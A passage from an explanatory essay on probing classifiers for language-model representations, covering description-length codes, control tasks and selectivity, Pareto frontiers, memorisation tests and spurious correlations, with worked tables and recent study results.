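where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label yᵢ after seeing the vector xᵢ. This is the probe's cross-entropy again, added up over the labels. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must also pay to send it, and a probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary labels is expensive to send. The description length is the total cost of the labels and the probe.

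Voita and Titov calculate it in two ways. In the variational code, Alice pays for the probe explicitly. She and Bob agree in advance on a distribution α over possible weights, called the prior. Alice then learns a second distribution, β, which describes the weights that she needs and how precisely she needs them. The length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

where θ stands for the probe's weights and E_β is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the probe and the second is the cost of the labels. If a weight can vary widely without harming the predictions, Alice can send it imprecisely, which costs very little. Training minimises the sum of the two terms.

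The online code never sends the probe. Alice sends a first block of labels at the full price, and then both of them train the same probe on that block, starting from the same random seed. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a probe learns from few examples, the remaining labels soon take few bits to encode.

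Suppose there are 16 labels and four possible tags, so that a label costs 2 bits at full price. Invented probabilities for a real task and a control task might give these costs:

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Real: probability of correct tag | Real: bits | Control: probability of correct tag | Control: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | none | 0.25 | 8.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
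| 9–16 | 8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Total | | | 14.6 | | 24.0 |

After training on all 16 labels, the two probes might be equally accurate on new text, but their code lengths would still differ because the real task became predictable earlier. Voita and Titov used eleven steps, roughly doubling the data each time, from 0.1% to all of it.

### What the code lengths show for ELMo

Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and their MLP probe, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and low selectivity. Compression in the table is how many times shorter the code is than a uniform code, which uses the same number of bits for every label. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free word vector.

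| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / control (%) | Variational code: real / control (kilobits) | Compression: real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 31.32 / 19.09 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 59.76 / 10.85 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 49.67 / 8.33 |

On layer 1, the two accuracies are within 6 points of each other, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. The online code gives a similar result, 96 kilobits against 515. On layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the real tags still have the shorter code. (Keeping training words out of the test data would also lower the control accuracy, which reduces the need for description length.)

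The variational method removes units that the probe doesn't need, so it also shows how large a probe each task requires. On layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to find small probes like these by trial and error.

Code length is also less sensitive to arbitrary choices. Across ten probe sizes and depths, the layer 1 code for the real tags stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits. The random seed changed whether the probe was more accurate on layer 1 or layer 2, but the code was always clearly shorter for layer 1. The code for the random tags varied more, from 468 to 648 kilobits, but it was always far longer than the code for the real tags.

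Selectivity and code length favour different layers. The MLP's selectivity is higher on layer 2 (7.9, against 5.6 on layer 1), but the code for the real tags is shorter on layer 1. The results differ because a layer's selectivity also rises when random tags are harder to memorise from it. Subtracting the real task's code length from the control task's would favour layer 2 for the same reason, with a difference of 509 kilobits against 385 for layer 1. It makes more sense to use the real task's code length alone to find out where parts of speech are easiest to extract.

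However, a short code doesn't rule out memorisation. Layer 0 contains no context, so a probe on it can compress the real tags only by using the words themselves. Memorisation adds to the description length, but a probe will still memorise the words if doing so takes few bits and helps it predict the tags. Hewitt and colleagues note that their method of supplying the word to both probes would also work with description length.

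### What the code length depends on

Voita and Titov report that their two codes agree, and they do for parts of speech, but not for some other tasks. For named entities, the variational code is shorter on layer 1 than on layer 2 (27 kilobits against 30), while the online code is shorter on layer 2 (26 against 27). For coreference, which asks whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code on layer 2 is longer for trained ELMo than for a randomly initialised version (56.8 kilobits against 54.3), while the online code is shorter for the trained model (55 against 65). Most of these differences are small, but researchers use differences like these to rank layers.

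The variational code also depends on the prior. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pareto Probing* that a researcher can choose a prior that gives a favoured probe a short code, even if nobody would call that probe simple.

Which representation looks better can also depend on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, give an example in which the label indicates whether the number of ones at certain secret positions in a string of bits is odd or even. One representation is the label with errors, say 10% of the time, and the other is the raw string. With a handful of examples, the noisy label is much better, since a probe can copy it and be right 90% of the time. With somewhat more examples than there are bits in the string, a suitable algorithm can work out the secret positions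 and predict every label from the raw string. The representation that scores better on accuracy or description length would therefore change as the dataset grew. Whitney and colleagues propose setting a target loss first and then measuring how many examples, or how many surplus bits, a probe needs to reach it.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, went further and defined information as what a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples. Both had worked on the 2020 paper that recommended the most accurate probe, but they now criticise its analysis for considering only the limit of unlimited data. Under their new definition, processing a sentence can add information. With very few examples of dependency labels, the estimate for BERT was negative because probes on its long vectors overfitted, while the estimate for fastText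 was already positive. They prefer a curve over the number of examples to a single total, and note that description length keeps growing with the dataset.

### Are the two approaches equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that selectivity and the information-theoretic approach are closer than they look. They start by rearranging the formula for a probe's cross-entropy:

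H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T) is the same for every probe, so cross-entropy can be low either because the representation is informative, which makes I(T; R) large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the KL term small. Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate these two possibilities, and Pimentel and colleagues had called the choice between them a false dichotomy. The formula supports Hewitt and Liang when a researcher compares two representations, because the one with the lower loss may be easier for the probe to learn from without being more informative.

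Zhu and Rudzicz compare control tasks, which randomise the labels, with baselines such as fastText, which replace the representation. They find that if both methods use cross-entropy, their errors differ only by terms unrelated to the representation. But the derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's tasks, each word type keeps its random label, so a vector that identifies the word also determines the label.

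*Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompts the language model for the tags instead of training a separate classifier on the activations. This method got 74.48% of the random tags right, 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy depends only on the probe, since the representation also helps by identifying the word.

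Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments also show little agreement between the two criteria. Zhu and Rudzicz scored more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria and compared the two orderings with Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They say the criteria agree highly because these values are similar to the correlations between accuracy-based and entropy-based versions of the same criterion. But those correlations are also below 0.18, so those orderings are nearly unrelated too.

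### Accuracy against complexity

By late 2020, Pimentel no longer recommended accuracy alone. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that optimising only accuracy or only simplicity gives absurd results. The most accurate probe measures what the sentence contains. The simplest probes do best on one-hot vectors, which just give each word type its own number, because knowing the word is enough to predict most tags.

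Their alternative is to plot every probe's accuracy against its complexity and keep those that no other probe beats on both. These probes form the Pareto frontier. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results can illustrate the idea, with control accuracy standing in for complexity. Five of their nine probes are on the frontier:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 |
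| Linear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 |
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 |

Choosing by selectivity gives the first of these probes, while choosing by accuracy gives the last. In the full list, the final 0.3 points of accuracy come with 22 points of extra memorisation.

Pimentel and colleagues instead measure a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size. For MLPs, they shuffle the labels separately for every token and measure how many the probe can memorise in its training data. They compare representations by the area under each frontier, called the hypervolume, but advise against reporting that number without the frontier itself.

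With complexity measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity on parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task, because a dictionary of the training labels gets 86% of English parts of speech right, so context can add little. On a harder task, building a whole dependency tree, the English hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27. Pimentel and Cotterell later disputed the need for harder tasks, because their curves distinguished representations on parts of speech when training data were scarce.

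### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Selectivity has become the usual check on a probe's accuracy. Barez and colleagues present it as the baseline for interpreting accuracy, and *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. Li and Subramani use selectivity as a main measure and also subtract the linear probe's selectivity from the MLP's. When the difference is negative, they infer that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because the MLP may be just as good at the real task and better at memorising random labels, as it was on ELMo.

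Researchers also adapt the control to the shortcuts a probe could exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Selectivity here is the probe's AUROC minus the control probe's. It was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis and averaged 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B.

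*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses selectivity to reject six results. Its MLP probes appeared to decode an object's colour from all six models tested, with the right answer among their top ten guesses 82–88% of the time, but control probes with shuffled labels scored 88–99%. Memorisation can't explain the control scores, because the test inputs were new. More likely, there are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most of them. Using a control to catch misleading results is easier to defend than choosing whichever probe has the highest selectivity, since it doesn't assume that a good probe must be bad at memorising.

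Description length seems to be less common, and some researchers combine it with a control task. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series model, calculates an online code for both the real and the control labels. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), on models that process images and text, reports accuracy, selectivity, cross-entropy and a lower bound on mutual information. Plain accuracy is also still used. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports the test accuracy of a linear probe with a penalty on large weights.

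Some researchers now train both simple and complex probes and check whether their conclusions change. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that non-linear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions, and kept the linear ones for its main experiments. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated one of its analyses with an MLP, which did slightly better where the linear probe had done well but recovered nothing more where the linear probe had done badly. This was evidence that the linear probe hadn't failed merely because it was linear.

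## How much can be solved from words already seen in training?

A memorised tag is useful only if the same word turns up again in the test. When Zhang and Bowman gave their part-of-speech probes less labelled text, fewer of the test words had appeared in it. They used all the training sentences from the Penn Treebank, then 10% and 1% of them:

| Training sentences used | Most frequent tag for each word (%) | Untrained network (%) | Best trained network (%) |
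|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

The untrained scores are for the first recurrent layer. The trained network's lead grew from 3.2 points with all the sentences to 20.3 with 1% of them, a few hundred sentences. With that little data, the untrained network did worse than a list of each word's most frequent tag. It also did worse than the random word vectors it took as input, which scored 79.5%. Its random weights had mixed in the neighbouring words, which made the probe's task harder.

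Zhang and Bowman suggest that a probe with plenty of training data memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. But a probe trained on 1% of the data also has fewer examples for learning any rule, so comparing the two can't separate memorisation from slow learning. A cleaner test keeps the amount of training data fixed and compares the probe's accuracy on words that were in that data with its accuracy on words that weren't.

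### Seen and unseen words

In *The Lazy Encoder*, Bisazza and Tump (2018) studied models that translate from French. They first gave a made-up yes/no feature to a random half of the words. When the same words occurred in training and testing, a linear classifier predicted this feature from static word vectors with 86% accuracy, and a non-linear one with 98%. They then split the 30,000-word vocabulary in two, trained on words from one half and tested on words from the other. Classifiers using static vectors now predicted tense, number and gender no better than guessing the most common label, but those using vectors from the final recurrent layer, which depend on context, still did clearly better.

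With contextual vectors, however, this split doesn't fully separate training words from test words, because a training word's vector can carry information about its neighbours, some of which may be test words.

A simpler option is to use an ordinary test set and score only the words that never occurred in training. Rosa, Musil and Mareček (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, explain why this comparison misleads. The unseen words in a test set are mostly rare, while the seen ones are often common. If a probe does worse on the unseen words, rare words may just be harder to tag. Their method makes the two groups comparable:

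1. Split the training sentences at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train the probe on half A only.
3. Run it on the usual test set.
4. Call a word "seen" if it occurs in A but not in B, and "unseen" if it occurs in B but not in A.
5. Subtract the accuracy on unseen words from the accuracy on seen words.

Suppose "samovar" occurs in one training sentence. A coin toss decides whether that sentence goes into half A or half B, so "samovar" is equally likely to be seen or unseen, and its rarity affects both groups alike. The method ignores words that occur in both halves. If the probe has memorised nothing, its accuracy on seen and unseen words should match, and any extra accuracy on seen words measures memorisation. Rosa and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with different splits and pooled the results.

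The method strongly favours rare words. If a word occurs in k training sentences, the chance that they all land in half A is about (1/2)ᵏ, and the same goes for half B. A word in two sentences therefore counts in half of the splits, a word in five sentences in one out of 16, and a word in ten sentences in one out of 512. Words like "the" never count. Rosa and colleagues defend leaving out the most common words, because a network may reasonably treat these as special cases, but they regard the shortage of medium-frequency words as a weakness.

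### Results for a Czech translation model

They tested the method on a model that translates Czech into English, probing for parts of speech in both its static word vectors and its contextual output vectors. The gaps below come from unrounded figures:

| Vectors and probe | 50 sentences: seen / unseen (%) | Gap | 30,000 sentences: seen / unseen (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, linear | 98.5 / 74.3 | 24.1 | 93.5 / 88.0 | 5.4 |
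| Static, MLP | 98.5 / 76.6 | 21.8 | 98.4 / 94.2 | 4.1 |
| Contextual, linear | 90.5 / 87.3 | 3.3 | 95.8 / 95.9 | 0.0 |
| Contextual, MLP | 97.7 / 93.3 | 4.4 | 97.7 / 96.1 | 1.6 |

For a linear probe on static vectors, the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen words shrinks as the training data grow. Accuracy on unseen words rises because the probe has more examples of each part of speech. Accuracy on seen words falls, probably because a weighted sum can fit a few hundred arbitrary words but not many thousands.

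On contextual vectors, the linear probe's gap is small, at 3.3 points with 50 sentences, and disappears with 30,000. Even the 3.3-point gap is doubtful, because accuracy on unseen words had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across splits.

The Czech result seems to favour linear probes, even though Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 71.2% of random tags right on ELMo. The two results are compatible because a probe may be able to memorise random tags without relying much on memorisation for real ones. But the Czech result covers mainly rare words, and a probe has the most chances to memorise common ones.

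The table also helps show whether an MLP's extra accuracy comes from memorising words. With 30,000 sentences of contextual vectors, the MLP beats the linear probe by 1.9 points on seen words but by only 0.2 on unseen ones, so nearly all of its advantage comes from memorising. On static vectors, it leads by 4.9 points on seen words and 6.2 on unseen ones, so it has learned something about parts of speech that the linear probe missed and that carries over to new words.

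### Overlap in 17 datasets

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for the same problem in 17 datasets covering ten tasks. In edge probing, the probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence, called spans, and predicts a label. For example, it might label "Barack Obama" as a person, or decide whether "Barack Obama" and "he" refer to the same individual. Ray Choudhury and Kalra define three ways of answering from memory, without using any vectors:

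- **Mem-Exact** covers test items that also occur in the training data with only one label.
- **Mem-Freq** predicts a repeated item's label from how often it had each label in training.
- **Mem-Uniform** is a baseline that gives every label the same chance.

Mem-Exact reportedly solves 97.11% of the part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank and 86.87% of the items in CoNLL-2003, a dataset of named entities. It solves only 5.2% of SPR-1, which covers properties such as whether a participant in an event is aware of it. The low figure makes sense because SPR-1's labels apply to pairs of spans, and the same pair rarely occurs twice.

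Mem-Exact's 97.11% can't fit its definition, though, because Mem-Freq solves 42.03% of the same dataset. If Mem-Freq includes words with a single label, its share should be at least as large as Mem-Exact's, and if it excludes them, the two shares shouldn't add up to 139%. More likely, 97.11% is the share of test words that occur anywhere in the training data, which agrees with the 2.9% of unknown words that Brants found in the same corpus. Memorisation alone would label fewer of them correctly; Zhang and Bowman's list of most frequent tags scored 89.9%.

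### What happens without the repeated items

Ray Choudhury and Kalra next trained probes on BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, and on random encoders with the same architectures. They removed the Mem-Exact items from the test sets and measured the drop as a percentage of the original accuracy:

drop = 100 × (original − filtered) / original

Filtering out repeated items lowered a linear probe's accuracy on Penn Treebank parts of speech by 13.88% on BERT and by 62.46% on a random version of it. Accuracy fell more for the random encoders than for the trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets, and more than twice as much in eight of those. The 11 seem to include a coreference dataset where the random encoders lost more only after Ray Choudhury and Kalra had balanced the labels. In four of the other six, few items were repeated, so filtering changed little.

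They conclude that random encoders score well in probing largely because of these repeated items, and that simple probes separate trained from random encoders once the items are gone. The original accuracies, worked out here from the filtered ones and the drops, support this only in part. The scores are for linear probes on BERT:

| Task | Mem-Exact (%) | All items: trained / random (%) | After filtering: trained / random (%) |
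|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.11 | 96.8 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 24.8 |
| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 86.87 | 96.8 / 82.8 | 88.0 / 54.3 |
| Type of dependency (Penn Treebank) | 62.17 | 86.6 / 52.6 | 78.6 / 33.6 |
| Whether a dependency exists (Penn Treebank) | 68.04 | 68.9 / 66.3 | 64.5 / 63.1 |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3.35 | 56.2 / 22.6 | 55.1 / 22.4 |

For parts of speech, filtering widens the gap between the encoders from 31 points to 59, and for named entities from 14 to 34. The 31-point gap is already large before filtering, whereas Zhang and Bowman found a near-tie. They used MLP probes on the first layer of a recurrent network, while these are linear probes on BERT's top layer. For relations between nouns, the encoders are 34 points apart with hardly any filtering. When the task is to decide whether two words are linked, filtering doesn't separate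 the encoders. On RoBERTa, the random encoder scores slightly higher, 64.2% to 63.9%.

The filtered test sets also have the flaw that Rosa and colleagues described. The remaining part-of-speech data consists mostly of words absent from the training text, which are likely to be unusual. The trained encoder's drop of 13.88% may therefore reflect harder words as much as the loss of memorised ones. Comparing the two encoders on the same filtered items is still fair, but a trained encoder can score higher without using context, by giving similar vectors to similar words. In the Czech experiment, static vectors were enough for 88.0% accuracy on unseen words.

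### Is description length still needed?

Voita and Titov had proposed description length partly because trained and random encoders often got similar accuracies. Ray Choudhury and Kalra reply that cleaning the test data solves the same problem with an ordinary probe. They add a theoretical argument, based on an approximation for simple models and large datasets:

L ≈ L(labels | best probe) + (p/2) log₂ n

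The two terms are again the number of bits needed to send the labels and the number needed to send the probe, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of labelled examples. Linear probes on BERT and on its random counterpart have the same p and n, so by this formula they take the same number of bits to send. Only the first term, which is the ordinary training loss, would then differ between the encoders. They therefore question whether description length is inherently better for comparing encoders, at least on large datasets.

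A rough calculation shows that this formula gives much longer code lengths than the codes Voita and Titov used. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's Penn Treebank data have 950,028 training examples, so a linear probe with 34,560 weights would need (34,560 / 2) × log₂ 950,028, or about 343 kilobits, for its weights alone. Voita and Titov encoded both the probe and the labels for ELMo's first layer in 85 kilobits, with a much larger MLP. Their variational code uses few bits for weights that the probe hardly needs, and how many weights it needs depends on the vectors. The practical argument for cleaning the test data is stronger than the argument from this formula. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that they don't mean their paper as a general criticism of description length.

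### Larger models

These experiments all used older models, but vectors in newer models also encode which word is being processed. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover the input token from its vector in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and several embedding models. Accuracy started high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. This helps explain why early layers in newer models have low selectivity. Li and Subramani also found that accuracy was high for frequent dictionary forms and inflections, while rare ones accounted for most errors. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so would having more examples of the frequent forms to learn from.

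Datta and colleagues ran one of the stricter recent tests, a letter-counting study that used different words for training and testing. Their linear probes still scored above 80% at most layers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. New words can share pieces with old ones, as "blueberry" and "strawberry" share "berry", so a probe might have memorised the pieces. A second version of the test therefore used different tokens for training and testing. Accuracy in the early layers of Qwen2.5 3B was above 90%, which memorised labels can't explain.

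Holding out words has a cost, however. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split a word's average vector in a given grammatical class into parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what word i has in common across its uses, and β(c) is what all words in class c share. γ(i, c) is specific to the combination of word and class, such as "walk" as a verb. This last term was present in all six language models tested. It grew from layer to layer and contained information about the class that β(c) lacked. A probe that wasn't trained on "walk" can't have learned what is specific to "walk" as a verb, so a test on new words alone may understate what the model encodes about familiar ones.

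When the label belongs to a whole sentence, there is no single word to hold out. *Structured but Silent* (2026) instead compares its probes with classifiers that receive only the text, which show roughly how accurate a probe could be using the wording alone. The probes predict which capabilities a user's request calls for, on three scales. On 220 requests with misleading surface words, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 60.45% of the time, while the text classifiers did so between 35.91% and 38.64% of the time.

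Random encoders are still used as a baseline, and they don't always do well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested four kinds of probe on statements about animals, using one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With trained weights, every probe separated true from false statements perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. With random weights, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, close to chance. This may be because the truth of a statement depends on how its words combine, so memorising individual words doesn't help a probe much.

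Sentiment is different, since individual words like "awful" can reveal it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a BERT with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon.) The paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised networks and formally testing whether the trained network's result stands out. For probing, this test eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects considerably smaller.

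## Can a probe succeed by reading a correlated property?

A probe that has memorised words does badly on words absent from its training data. But a probe can also learn a rule that works on new words but detects the wrong property. Suppose a probe has to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and most of the contradicting sentences in the data contain a negation such as "never" or "nobody". The probe may learn to detect negation instead, and it will then score just as well on new sentences if negation and contradiction go together there too.

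A control task with random labels doesn't reveal this problem. The labels are unrelated to negation, so detecting negation doesn't help a probe predict them. The probe's selectivity is therefore high, which looks like evidence that the model represents contradiction.

### How much accuracy can a correlation provide?

Suppose each example has two yes/no labels, one for the intended property and one for another, and κ is the share of examples on which the labels agree. A probe that ignores the intended property and predicts the other label perfectly is right whenever the two labels agree, so its accuracy is κ. With balanced labels, κ = 0.5 means the labels are unrelated and the probe is at chance. At κ = 0.9, the probe scores 90% without using the intended property.

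Any probe's accuracy splits into two parts:

accuracy = κ × (accuracy where the labels agree) + (1 − κ) × (accuracy where they disagree)

When the labels for the two properties agree on 95% of examples (κ = 0.95), a probe that reads only the wrong property scores 95%, and a perfect probe scores 100%. On examples where the labels disagree, the probe that reads the wrong property scores 0%, while the perfect probe still scores 100%. Researchers who suspect that a probe is reading a correlated property therefore look for or construct such examples.

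### Does it help if the intended property is easy to read?

One might hope that a probe would ignore the other property when the intended one is enough for perfect accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it may not. Their result rests on four main assumptions:

- The representation is frozen, and some of its neurons depend only on the intended property while the rest depend on something else.
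- The neurons for the intended property are enough for a linear probe to classify every training example correctly.
- On the examples closest to that ideal probe's decision boundary, a weighted sum of the other neurons also predicts the property.
- Training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

Under these assumptions, the trained probe always gives some weight to the other neurons. A small invented case with two neurons shows why. Neuron 1 carries the property and neuron 2 carries something else:

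| Example | Property | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Distance from boundary, neuron 1 only | Distance from boundary, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | yes | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| C | no | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| D | no | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify all four examples correctly. The probe that uses only neuron 1 has a margin of 1, while the one that weights the neurons equally has a margin of 1.41, so training produces equal weights. The number of examples of each kind doesn't affect this result. It would be the same with a thousand copies of B and D for every A and C, even though neuron 2 would then usually indicate the wrong class. A researcher who looked at the weights would conclude that both neurons carry the property.

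The theorem doesn't give the size of the unwanted weight, and it applies to an idealised form of training. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution if its training data are perfectly separable and training continues indefinitely, but researchers often stop earlier or penalise large weights. Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with ordinary training.

### Detecting a property that isn't there

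In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues generated sentences of ten random words, using either number words such as "fifteen" or other words such as "device" and "cloud". They lengthened some sentences by adding the word "pad" ten times. They trained a small network to recognise sentences with number words, using only sentences with the same length label, so encoding length would not help the network with this task. Then they trained a probe to predict length from the network's representation.

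When number words and length were unrelated (κ = 0.5), the probe scored about 50%, which correctly indicated that the representation didn't contain length. As κ increased, the probe became more accurate because it was using the information about number words, although the network still didn't encode length.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with RoBERTa on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They trained the model to recognise contradictions using only examples without negation words, then probed it for negation. Probe accuracy was again about 50% at κ = 0.5 and rose with κ.

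In another test, the representation did contain the property. The probe scored about 94.5% at κ = 0.5, and its accuracy still rose with κ. Concluding that the property was present would have been correct, but part of the score at higher κ came from the other property.

To measure this effect, Kumar and colleagues define a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − A / A\*|

A is the probe's accuracy on the examples where the two labels disagree, and A\* is the accuracy of a "clean" probe on the same examples. A clean probe for negation is trained only on examples with the same contradiction label, so that contradiction can't help it. If the ordinary probe's accuracy were 60% and the clean probe's were 90%, ψ would be |1 − 60/90|, or 0.33. A ψ of 0 means the probe does as well as the clean one, and a ψ of 1 normally means it gets every such example wrong. In all three tests, the probe's ψ rose with κ.

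The score is useful only if the researcher already suspects a particular property and has labels for it. The data must also contain examples on which the labels disagree.

A probe that reads the wrong property can also mislead later analyses that depend on it. In amnesic probing, researchers use linear probes to find the directions that predict a property, remove those directions from the representation, and infer that the model was using the property if it gets worse at its task. Kumar and colleagues applied the removal step to classifiers trained not to use the property. On MultiNLI, where the property was negation, accuracy on the main task still fell to chance for every κ above 0.5, because the probes had also picked out directions needed for the task. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers relied on negation.

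### Grammar without meaning

Syntax is hard to separate from meaning when testing a probe, because the meanings of words often reveal how they fit together. In a sentence with "dog", "chased" and "ball", a reader can guess most of the structure from the words alone. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested probes on sentences with most of this help removed. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English treebank with nonce words, which look like English but mean nothing. Each nonce word had the same grammatical form as the word it replaced, so the correct tree stayed the same. They called these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

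They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Both probes estimate how many steps apart two words are in the dependency tree. The structural probe learns these distances directly, and its score is the correlation between predicted and true distances. The perceptron probe learns distances that produce the right tree, and its score is the percentage of links it finds, ignoring their direction and type.

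Every probe did worse on the Jabberwocky sentences. The perceptron probe's score fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, but the probe still beat the baselines. On BERT, it scored 20.4 points higher than the baseline that combined static word vectors with each word's position.

The structural probe lost more of its advantage. One baseline predicts the most common links for each sentence length without using the words, so it scores the same on both kinds of sentence. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next one.

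These drops are good evidence that the probes had used meaning, but weaker evidence about what the models encode. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the drops may be due to the probes, which they had trained only on ordinary sentences because they had too few nonce words to train on Jabberwocky sentences as well. These words had also appeared rarely or never in the language models' training data, so their vectors may have been unusual in other ways.

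Some grammatical structure also depends on meaning. In "ate pizza with a fork", the phrase "with a fork" modifies "ate", while in "ate pizza with anchovies", "with anchovies" modifies "pizza". If a nonce word replaces "fork" or "anchovies", even a human reader can't tell which structure is correct. Even a probe that read syntax perfectly would therefore show part of the drop.

### When each label comes from its own dataset

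Correlations are especially strong when researchers collect the examples for each label from a different source. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, meant to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, and trained linear probes on Qwen3-14B to predict the type of reasoning. At layer 32 of 40, accuracy was 100%. A comparison with shuffled labels gave p < 0.0002, so the probe had certainly found some difference between the three sets of questions. But a probe trained to predict which benchmark a question came from necessarily scored 100% too, because each benchmark supplied all the questions for one type of reasoning.

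Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict the activations from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted those predictions. The probe's accuracy fell to chance, about 33.5%. They conclude that the original separation came entirely from format.

I don't think this follows. Subtracting the benchmark's identity removes any average difference between the three groups, including a real difference in reasoning, so a linear probe's accuracy would have fallen to about chance either way. The paper acknowledges that the method may remove genuine information. Because κ = 1, the labels agree on every example, so no analysis of this data can separate the two explanations.

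A better design varies the two properties independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes that supposedly detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. Test questions usually have a standard benchmark format, while ordinary requests are free-form. The paper presents both tests and ordinary requests in both formats. The probes mostly responded to the benchmark format and didn't generalise to free-form prompts.

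Another way to break a correlation is to test the probe on a dataset from a different source. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, probed for language proficiency in 6,049 learner texts from nine corpora in seven languages. The proficiency labels ranged from beginner (A1) to advanced. The probes used vectors from seven embedding models, each of which represents a whole text as one vector.

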